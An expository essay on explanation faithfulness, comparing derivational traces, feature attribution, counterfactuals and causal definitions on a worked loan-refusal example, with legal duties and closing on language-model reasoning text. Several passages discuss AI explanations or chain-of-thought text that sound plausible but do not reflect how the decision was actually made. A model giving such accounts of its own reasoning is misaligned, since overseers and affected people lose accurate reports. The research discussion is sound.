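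People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. This suggests that both groups relied on a general idea of what makes a story moving. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses with theories about what usually causes what, and that they are right when the theory happens to match the actual cause.

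The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Some subjects may have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study, and some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experimenters also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the response. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might do better if someone interrupted them during the process and had them pay attention to it.

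*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that later researchers, in using the stocking study, have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that they compared the texture of the stockings without knowing why the last pair felt best.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to catch individuals giving reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had *not* chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they mentioned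 later, they detected no more than 26 per cent.

Independent raters found that explanations given after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as those given when there was no swap. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so those features could not have been the reasons for the original choice. Others fitted only the face that the participant had chosen. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it with jam and tea too, with shoppers detecting no more than a third of the swaps.

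*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether participants really fail to notice the swaps. It reports a computer version with 64 participants, who were afterwards asked to pick out the swapped pictures. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, and later identified 83 per cent of the ones they had let pass. Their pupils also widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they objected. With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. The card trick may work differently, since participants can't blame a computer error or pressing the wrong key.

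Ten people in the colour experiment never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown. They knew what they had chosen and still explained the other choice. This weakens the claim that people don't know their own choices, but it supports the more important point here, that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how a decision came about.

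People can also do much better with help. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A first person access*, repeated the face experiment but had an expert interviewer guide participants in describing some of their choices. With this guidance, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with about 20 per cent in the original protocol.

The strongest evidence in favour of self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. The correlation between each participant's reported and estimated weights averaged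 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

Participants reported their method less accurately, such as whether they had considered only the most important attribute. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, did worse than the participant on both weights and method. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an outsider can't infer.

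However, the weights summarise 100 decisions, so Morris and colleagues came closer to testing the general question than the instance question. Someone can know that they usually care most about size and still be wrong about why they chose a particular home.

### Four premises behind the argument for traces

A system with a derivational trace doesn't have to guess its reasons from general theories, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. But this alone does not make its explanations faithful. The argument needs four premises:

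1. The record is complete. It contains everything that the decision depended on.
2. The recorded steps caused the decision.
3. Selecting some steps for the explanation does not distort what happened.
4. Putting the selected steps into words adds nothing to them.

If all four are true, the explanation is faithful, but any of them can be false. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to verify claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" applies here too. They give this advice because researchers had regarded attention weights, which determine how much a neural network draws on each word, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on that view.

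**Completeness.** Suppose the loan program reads the limit of 0.4 from a settings file, and the trace does not record it. If the bank later changes the limit to 0.45, anyone who relies on the file to explain the old refusal will quote the wrong figure. An auditor could look for such gaps by replaying the run on a clean computer with only the program and the record. R1 can't run there without the settings file, so the gap would be obvious. On the bank's own computer, R1 could still read the file, and the replay might appear to succeed.

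The auditor should also compare every intermediate state, not just the decision, since the program can reach the same refusal in different ways. A successful replay does not prove that the record is complete, because a factor missing from the record may happen to have the same value both times. Changing the date, the branch or the user account between replays would reveal some of these factors. If the program uses random numbers or an outside service, the record must also include the values it received.

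A bank might use a statistical model to make its decisions and then run the five rules to produce a record for the file. For our applicant, the model and the rules both produce a refusal, so the trace looks correct. Each step in it follows from the one before, but none of the steps influenced the decision.

To find out, the auditor can remove rules and run the program again. Removing R1 is not enough. The program no longer finds a high burden, but it goes on to the missed payments and refuses anyway. The auditor has to remove the alternative route as well:

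| Rules removed | Decision if the rules decide | Decision if the statistical model decides |
|---|---|---|
| none | refuse | refuse |
| R1 | refuse | refuse |
| R2 and R4 | refuse | refuse |
| R1, R2 and R4 | approve | refuse |

Only the last test distinguishes a real trace from a decorative one, but it doesn't establish which of the two routes the program took in the original run. To find out, the auditor could put all the rules back and replace the number of missed payments with a meaningless entry such as "xyz". If the program tests the debts first, it never reads the entry and refuses as before. If it tests the missed payments first, it stops with an error.

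The same doubt applies to the reasoning text of language models, since a model can write a sensible argument that did not determine its answer.

A true statement such as "We refused your application because debts take 50 per cent of your income" can still mislead if it gives only some of the reasons for the decision. Forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, is one way to detect this. People see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision. For the loan, an auditor could show people the application and this statement, then ask what would happen if the debt payments were 900 instead of 1,500. Most would probably predict an approval, but the program still refuses when the auditor runs it with the lower payments.

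In this test, people predict the program's behaviour from the explanation, and what the program actually does determines whether they were right. The result therefore doesn't depend on their opinion of the explanation. Passing would show only that the explanation supports correct predictions for the cases tested.

**Wording.** Suppose a language model turns the trace into this letter:

> After reviewing your full application, we found that your debt payments take up half of your monthly income, which is above our limit of 40 per cent. We were concerned that you would struggle to repay a further loan.

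An auditor can check each statement in the letter against the record. The proportion of income appears in the entry for R1, and the limit appears in the rule itself. But the program did not review the full application, because it never read the missed payments. The record also contains no entry about a concern over repayment. Such a concern may well be why the bank has the rule, but nobody recorded the reason, and the letter presents it as part of the decision.

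MYCIN largely avoided adding details that were not in its trace by filling in fixed sentence templates. Language models write more naturally but can add such details, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens when models summarise execution logs. Matching each statement in an explanation to a trace entry catches additions but not omissions, so selection still has to be tested separately.

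Morris and colleagues' comparison with observers suggests another test. An auditor could show one person only the applications and decisions, show another the explanations as well, and ask both which rule produced each refusal. If the second person does no better, the explanations contain nothing about the process that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

### Explanations that depart from the trace on purpose

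Some researchers have argued that an explanation should not follow the trace at all. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, observed that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. When asked to account for a conclusion, human experts usually reconstruct a more direct argument for it instead of recounting every step and false start. This argument often draws on knowledge they did not use to reach the conclusion.

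Wick and Thompson's system REX did the same for expert systems, including one that diagnosed problems with concrete dams. It treated explanation as a separate problem. REX used its own knowledge of the field to build a *line of explanation* from the expert system's conclusion and the facts of the case. This could differ from the original line of reasoning, and a filter controlled how much of that reasoning the explanation had to follow.

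For the loan, a reconstructed explanation might be that the applicant already spends half their income on debts and has missed three payments, so they are probably struggling and a new loan would make things worse. This is a better argument for the refusal than the trace provides, because it connects the two facts, explains why they matter, and correctly suggests that paying off some debt will not be enough. But the program never read the missed payments and has no concept of struggling.

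A bank that used such an explanation could claim that the refusal was *justified*, which others could check against data on borrowers, but it could no longer claim that the explanation showed how the program decided. The difference matters most when the program makes a mistake, because a good reconstruction will hide a bug that leads to the right conclusion for the wrong reason. A tighter filter reduces this risk but brings the explanation closer to the trace that users found unhelpful.

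In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) went further and openly used the word as the name of a technique. They wanted an agent playing the video game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river, to explain its moves as if a person had made them. They collected remarks from people who explained their thinking aloud while playing, then trained a neural network to translate the state of the game and the agent's move into a similar remark. The agent chose its moves with a separate learning method, which assigned a numerical value to each possible move.

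In a comparison of agents that made the same moves, people preferred the one that gave these rationales to one that only announced its moves and one that displayed its numbers. The method is also fast and doesn't require the listener to know how the agent works. Such rationales may be enough for someone to feel comfortable playing alongside the agent.

However, this is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a text generator without any guarantee of faithfulness. If the frog jumps left because of a quirk in its learned values, the generator will probably still produce the explanation that it was avoiding a car, because that is what human players say in such situations. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour, using a theory of what usually causes it because they lack access to what caused it this time. Ehsan and colleagues did not claim that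 the rationales reveal the agent's actual decision process, but a user who hears a fluent first-person reason might easily assume that they do.

### Legal duties to give the actual reasons

A lender is not always free to choose between a faithful explanation and a convincing one. The European case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the administrative court in Vienna thought the customer was entitled to at least, among other things, the data behind each factor in the score and the mathematical formula that produced it.

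The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an account of what the company "actually applied", including which data it used and how. A reconstruction in the style of REX would therefore not be enough if it cited data that the program never used. The court also held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough on its own.

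A bank therefore can't comply by printing out a long derivational trace. It has to select from the trace and put the result into plain language, and either step can turn a faithful record into a misleading explanation. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Our applicant would then learn that the program refused them because of their debts and did not use their missed payments. They would also learn that it would have refused them for the missed payments if their debts had been lower, which the trace alone can't show.

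Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. National law cannot automatically deny access on that ground. The company must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A full trace could therefore be useful to a regulator even if the customer receives only a summary.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau noted in the Federal Register in April 2024 that these reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Under the regulation's official commentary, lenders must disclose any single factor that triggers an automatic refusal, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The American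 duty therefore covers less of the process than the European one.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a law firm's summary, lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons. *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), a guidance circular about the sample forms that lenders use to state their reasons, is now marked as archived on the CFPB's website. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the bureau issued a new circular on 5 May 2026, which advised lenders that they remain fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons when they use complex algorithms. The duty comes from the regulation, so it does not depend on either circular.

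For our applicant, the principal reason is the high debt burden. A letter that gave "poor payment history" instead would name a factor the program had not evaluated. The bank could still warn the applicant that the missed payments would lead to a refusal next time, as long as it kept this warning separate from the reason for the decision.

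## Feature attribution and counterfactuals applied to the same decision

A lender can work out a reason for a refusal even if its software keeps no record of the steps. Many tools for explaining individual decisions change the inputs, run the model again, and infer from the outputs which inputs mattered. This works for almost any model, including those whose internal steps nobody can read. We know exactly how the lending program works, so we can compare these tools' results with its trace.

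The refused applicant earns 3,000 a month and has a debt ratio of 0.5 and three missed payments. We compare this applicant with the approved applicant from earlier, who has the same income but a debt ratio of 0.3 and one missed payment.

### A score for each input

Feature attribution scores each input by its contribution to one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known tool for this. SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

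Let *F* be the set of inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over all *S* ⊆ *F* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The second bracket is the change in output when input *i* switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights that change so that φᵢ is the average change over all possible orders of switching the inputs.

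For the loan, let 1 stand for refusal and 0 for approval. We start from the approved applicant and switch the two inputs one at a time:

| Order of switching | Change due to debt ratio | Change due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payments first | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

The scores add up to 1, the whole difference between approval and refusal, with half of that total going to an input the program never read.

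SHAP normally replaces the single comparison applicant with an average over many applicants, but this does not change the split. Either input alone guarantees a refusal, so *v* is 1 once either is fixed. If the bank refuses 44 per cent of all applicants, each input gets a score of 0.28.

The choice of comparison matters more if we count income and debt payments as separate inputs. When we compare the refused applicant with the approved one, the debt payments get one half and income gets zero, because both people earn 3,000. If we instead compare the refused applicant with someone who earns 5,000, pays 1,500 on debts and has missed one payment, income gets one half and the debt payments get zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that attribution scores mean something only relative to those choices. They propose a ten-item checklist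 for researchers who report such scores.

LIME, another widely used method, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for variations of the case, giving more weight to variations close to the original. In the loan example, the two people's values have four combinations, three of which lead to refusal. If we weight them equally, the best-fitting linear formula gives each input 0.5 and adds a constant of 0.25. For the refused applicant, the formula gives 1.25, although the program's output was 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up a score for each input, only Shapley values always match the output while meeting two other reasonable conditions: an absent input gets no score, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

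For neural networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x* and adds up how strongly the output *F* responds to each input on the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The lending program jumps from approval to refusal, so we must imagine smoothing its limits slightly. All the credit then goes to whichever input crosses its limit first on the line from the baseline to the applicant. If the baseline person earns 3,000, pays 900 on debts and has missed no payments, the debts cross their limit halfway along the line and the missed payments two-thirds of the way, so the debts get all the credit. If the baseline person pays 600 and has missed one payment, the missed payments cross first and get all the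 credit. The first result agrees with the trace only by coincidence, since the calculation doesn't use the order of the rules.

### Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's circumstances that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they suggest that several different counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one.

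Changing a single input would not have helped our applicant. They needed to have missed at most one payment, and to have either debt payments of at most 1,200 or an income of at least 3,750. Even someone who pays off their debt cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and include how easily a fact can change in their list of considerations for choosing a counterfactual.

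One can also look for inputs that were enough to guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs had been. Write *v* for the applicant's values and *f* for the program. A set *X* of inputs is sufficient if

for every possible applicant *x*: if *x* agrees with *v* on all inputs in *X*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*).

A set of feature values that guarantees a decision is a *minimal sufficient reason*, or abductive explanation, if no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) computed such reasons for neural networks by translating the networks into constraints for a solver. It found that minimal sufficient reasons are easier to compute than the smallest possible sufficient sets.

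If income and debt payments are separate inputs, the refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons: the income and debt payments together, and the missed payments alone. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the "complete reason" for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the loan, the complete reason has the same two parts as the provenance polynomial.

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are closely connected. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, also study *necessary reasons*, which others call contrastive explanations. These are minimal sets of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed. The loan refusal has two such sets. One contains income and missed payments, and the other contains debt payments and missed payments. Each set includes an input from every sufficient reason, because the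 refusal stands as long as any sufficient reason is unchanged.

### Reversing the order of the rules

Moving R2 and R4 to the front changes the trace but no decision. The other explanations stay the same too:

| Explanation | Debts tested first | Missed payments tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | debts ½, missed payments ½ | the same |
| Changing one input | no effect for either | the same |
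| Counterfactual | lower debt ratio and fewer missed payments | the same |
| Sufficient reasons | debts; missed payments | the same |
| Trace | debts | missed payments |

Let *P* and *Q* be two programs that give the same output for every valid input, and let *E* be any method that calculates explanations from inputs and outputs alone. However many inputs it tests, *E* has the same information about both programs, so it must produce the same explanation for both. If the two programs reached a decision in different ways, that explanation either omits the difference or is wrong about one of them.

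Integrated gradients was designed to give attributions that do not depend on how a network calculates its outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues make "implementation invariance" an axiom, meaning that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs must receive the same attributions. They define attribution as assigning credit or blame for the output to the inputs, and this definition does not refer to the network's internal calculation. Training can produce different internal settings for the same function just because it started from different random numbers, and they do not want such differences to change the scores.

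*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about models that people can read. A decision tree tests its inputs in a fixed order, but another tree may test them in a different order and always reach the same decision. Most training procedures pick one of these trees arbitrarily. On a data set about whether people would accept a coupon, McTavish and colleagues found about 666 trees that were nearly as good as the best one, but only about 55 of them differed in any decision. They therefore convert each tree into a logical formula that has no order. For the loan, the formula would be "refuse if the burden is high or the history is poor".

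The formula also has a practical advantage. If an application lacks the income figure, a program that starts with R1 gets stuck, even though three missed payments are enough to decide the case. This example also shows that the argument about *P* and *Q* covers only valid inputs. Incomplete or meaningless entries can reveal the order, as they did in the auditor's "xyz" test.

McTavish and colleagues have a strong point when a training procedure chose the order of the checks and nobody intended anything by it, but sometimes people object to the order itself. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. SHAP would divide the responsibility roughly equally between her gender and her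 credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. A bank that checked everyone's credit first and then rejected the remaining women would make the same decisions and get the same SHAP scores, but it would reject Alice because of her credit.

### What the applicant can do with the answer

The trace accurately describes how the decision was made, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should do next, because paying off debt alone would not change the decision. The counterfactual includes both changes the applicant needs to make.

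Wachter and colleagues list three aims for an explanation: helping someone understand a decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change. The trace best serves the first aim and the counterfactual the third, but contesting the decision takes both. Suppose the three missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. An applicant who saw only the trace would not know that this error will block the next application. An applicant who saw only the counterfactual might get the error corrected and expect the bank to reverse its decision, even though the debts would still be too high.

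Wachter and colleagues see it as an advantage that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on outside facts without describing the system's internal logic. A modern model's internal state can consist of millions of connected variables, which would mean little to a layperson. Companies can also give counterfactuals without disclosing their algorithms. The lending program's trace is only two lines long, so there is much less reason to avoid its internal logic.

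### Which factor caused the refusal?

The trace records that R1 and R3 ran, but an auditor may want more than that before concluding that the debts *caused* the refusal. Under the usual legal test, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither factor passes, because the other would still have led to a refusal. Taken literally, the test implies that nothing about this applicant caused the refusal.

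Philosophers and computer scientists have long discussed cases like this. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Most people would call Suzy's throw the cause, even though the bottle would have shattered without it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) mention a version from law, where two fires advance on a house and the first burns it down before the second arrives.

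Their solution is to describe the situation with equations that include the steps in between. For the lending program, these are:

```
high burden   =  debt ratio above 0.4
poor history  =  two or more missed payments, AND NOT high burden
refuse        =  high burden OR poor history
```

Here "poor history" means that the program concluded during the run that the history was poor. The second line contains "AND NOT high burden" because the program stops before R2 if the burden is high. In the applicant's run, "high burden" was true, "poor history" was false and "refuse" was true.

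Under Halpern's definition, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had, changing the fact would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the fact meets the first two conditions.

To test whether the debts are an actual cause, we hold "poor history" at its actual value, false, and lower the debt ratio to 0.3. Neither the first nor the second line then leads to a refusal, so the debts are an actual cause. To test the missed payments, we reduce them to one. "High burden" is still true, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot prevent the refusal, so the missed payments are not an actual cause. If the program tests the missed payments first, the "AND NOT" moves to the first line, and the missed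 payments are an actual cause while the debts are not.

Only the intermediate states distinguish the two inputs. Without them, all that remains is "refuse = high debt ratio OR missed payments", which treats both inputs alike. Under Halpern's definition, the two inputs are then a cause only together, and each is part of that cause. This is much like the equal split of the Shapley values.

This approach is open to reasonable objections. To isolate the route the program took, the test of the debts uses a run with a low debt ratio, three missed payments and no finding of poor history. The program could never produce such a run, so some readers may find the test artificial. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to show that one definition of causation is the right one, and instead judges a definition by how well it handles examples.

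The result also depends on which variables the model includes. In the earlier version of the lending program that draws both intermediate conclusions before it applies a refusal rule, "high burden" and "poor history" are both true, so holding them at their actual values no longer separates the debts from the missed payments. We would have to add variables for whether R3 and R4 fired. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model describes the situation best. For software, a trace helps settle such arguments because it records which states the program went through, but we also need the rules to work out what would have happened otherwise.

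Computing time is an obstacle for larger systems because the number of sets of variables that might have to be held fixed grows exponentially. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. Their method holds different sets of variables at their actual values, changes the suspected cause, and calculates how much the outcome depends on that cause on average. It gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, and under certain conditions the score is positive exactly when the suspected cause counts as a cause under Halpern's definition. On a small artificial model, the method agreed with the definition in all ten comparisons. For Alice, it ranks gender above credit, but without the step that holds variables fixed, it ranks credit first.

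The method can miss a cause that shows up only under a rare combination of circumstances. It also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened. The lending program can serve as its own model, but a bank with only a table of past decisions would have to build one.

### Debrief: replaying a decision without a full trace

An agent that can rerun its own decision process may not need to record every rule that fires. Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) describes Debrief, a system that explained the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. Over 6,000 rules fired in a typical mission, but Debrief recorded only the important decisions and what had changed in the agent's working memory since the previous one, which took several hundred memory entries.

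After the mission, a user could select a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and ask why. Debrief then worked as follows:

1. It recalled the situation in which the agent had made the decision.
2. It ran the decision again in a copy of the agent, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the recalled situation led to the same choice.
3. It removed one attribute of the situation at a time and ran the decision again. If the agent chose something else, the attribute counted as significant.
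4. If the significant attribute was a complex object, such as the enemy aircraft, it tested that object's own attributes in the same way.
5. It reported the significant attributes, along with what the agent might have done under slightly different circumstances.

Explaining the weapons decision took seven of these simulations. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and the other five showed which facts about it mattered, including that it was known to be hostile and that the agent had permission to engage. Debrief also stored general versions of its results so it could explain similar decisions later with fewer simulations.

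Johnson wanted to leave out the individual rules because users of earlier systems had found rule traces too detailed. But Debrief still had access to the agent's intermediate conclusions, which SHAP does not use. The situations it recalled included, for example, the agent's belief that it had permission to engage. A user could ask about these conclusions too, and Debrief would look for the decision that had produced them.

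Removing one attribute at a time is a but-for test, so in the loan case it would identify neither the debts nor the missed payments as significant. Debrief could identify the debts as significant only if "refuse under R3" and "refuse under R4" counted as different decisions. It would then need a record of which rule had fired, the kind of detail it was designed to filter out.

Johnson also reports that Debrief could overlook cases where the agent acted because something was absent, unless the programmers had given the missing information an explicit value such as "unknown". Naval reserve pilots who tried the system found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour, and often wanted to ask about the beliefs they mentioned. Johnson gives no figures for how often the explanations were right.

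### When attribution scores mislead

The equal scores for the loan at least summarize fairly how the decision depends on the inputs, but Shapley values don't always do this. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that an input can get a score of zero although it belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, while an input that belongs to none gets a higher score. These errors occur even when the values are computed exactly, without the approximations that software uses to save time. Huang and Marques-Silva also proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

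Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the first input determines the output and the second makes no difference. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning that the first input is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. But if we know that the second input is 1, the expected output is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it to 1. These two changes cancel out, so the first input gets a score of 0, while the second gets 0.25.

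One could reply that Shapley values measure how each input moves the output away from the average, not which input guarantees it. This is legitimate to measure, but a reader who takes a score of zero to mean "played no part" will draw the wrong conclusion. The examples also do not show how often such errors occur in practice, and supporters of SHAP point to its long record of use in scientific discoveries. Létoffé and colleagues answer that wide use does not make the method rigorous, and think researchers should reassess the most important conclusions they have based on SHAP.

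They also propose a correction that keeps the Shapley formula but defines *v*(*S*) as 1 if the inputs in *S* guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. An input then scores zero if and only if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. They compared the resulting tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.84 and 0.7 for two decision trees, but 0 for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The two tools therefore often disagree about which inputs matter most, though this does not establish which ranking is more useful to people.

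For the loan decision, the corrected scores are further from the trace than the original ones. With income, debt payments and missed payments as three separate inputs, missed payments get ⅔ and the other two get ⅙ each, because missed payments guarantee a refusal alone, whereas income and debt payments do so only together. The program never read the missed payments, yet they have the highest score. Reversing the order of the rules would not change the scores, since *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that any two trees that always make the same decisions have the same corrected scores.

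*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what people can infer from attribution scores that are *complete* and *linear*. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. They are linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

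A user may want to know whether raising a particular input would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for inferring this from such feature attribution scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is because the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant's case. Changing the model's behaviour there, while keeping it exactly the same near the applicant, can produce almost any score. Models that behave very differently near the applicant can also have identical scores.

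This is a worst-case result that does not cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For our applicant, whose debts have a positive Shapley value, a single run with lower debts is enough to show that reducing debts alone would not help.

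*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a further limit for strongly correlated inputs, as debts and missed payments may well be. Several models can then fit the same data almost equally well but rely on different inputs. No ranking of the inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable across such models and complete. A computer has checked the four-line proof.

### Networks with no readable steps

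Attribution is still useful for complex models. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which is true of the five lending rules, but they developed SHAP for models that even experts struggle to interpret. A log of every multiplication in a neural network that examines medical images would be a complete record of the calculation, but it would have no steps that a doctor could recognise as "high burden" or "fever". A map of the parts of the image that most affected the result is much more useful, even if it leaves out how the network used them.

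Attribution also needs relatively little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network. The ideas behind sufficient reasons and actual causation can also help with images. According to *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), the tool ReX looks for minimal sets of pixels that are enough to reproduce a network's original classification. Agents built on language models combine a neural network with a readable log of actions, and researchers have begun to compare attribution with traces for these agents.

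Even for networks, researchers can test the scores against what happens inside. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to internal features of a network and compared the scores with the effects of changing those features directly. In one test, the researchers inserted a signal of positive or negative sentiment and checked whether SHAP ranked the features that carried it above the others. SHAP's ranking scored 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted such a signal, the ranking scored only 0.520 and 0.509, although a separate measurement registered the deletion correctly in 77 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads changes over many features, each too small to detect. A high SHAP score for a feature is therefore better evidence that it had an influence than a low score is that it had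 none.

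## Whether a language model's reasoning text is a derivational trace

Many language models write out a series of steps before they answer a question. This reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, can run to dozens of pages, and it tends to read like a person's notes on the way to a solution. Suppose a bank gives such a model its five lending rules and the application of our refused applicant, and the model writes:

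> Debt payments are 1,500 and income is 3,000, so the ratio is 0.5. This is above 0.4, so the burden is high. Under R3, the answer is to refuse.

These are the same steps as in the lending program's trace, and each of them is correct. But the lending program could not reach R3 without first finding a high burden, and it never read the missed payments. The language model processes the whole application, including the missed payments, before it writes its first word. It might have produced the refusal because of those payments, or because applications worded like this one mostly ended in refusal in its training data. The text is a derivational trace only if it records the steps that produced the answer, not just steps that could have produced it.

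A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates each token from everything before it. Its reasoning text is therefore part of the input to its answer, unlike a letter that a bank officer writes to explain a decision already made. The reasoning text can affect the answer, but a model's output doesn't necessarily depend on everything in its input.

People who call this text "reasoning" may mean that it is *useful* (models answer correctly more often when they write it), that its steps are *valid* (each follows from the facts and the earlier steps), or that the answer *depends* on the steps (different steps would have led to a different answer). The text is a derivational trace only if the answer depends on its steps, which neither usefulness nor validity guarantees.

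Reasoning text is clearly useful. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that two open models were more accurate on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning. Accuracy rose from 30.5 to 70.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 21.4 to 89.9 per cent for GLM-5.2.

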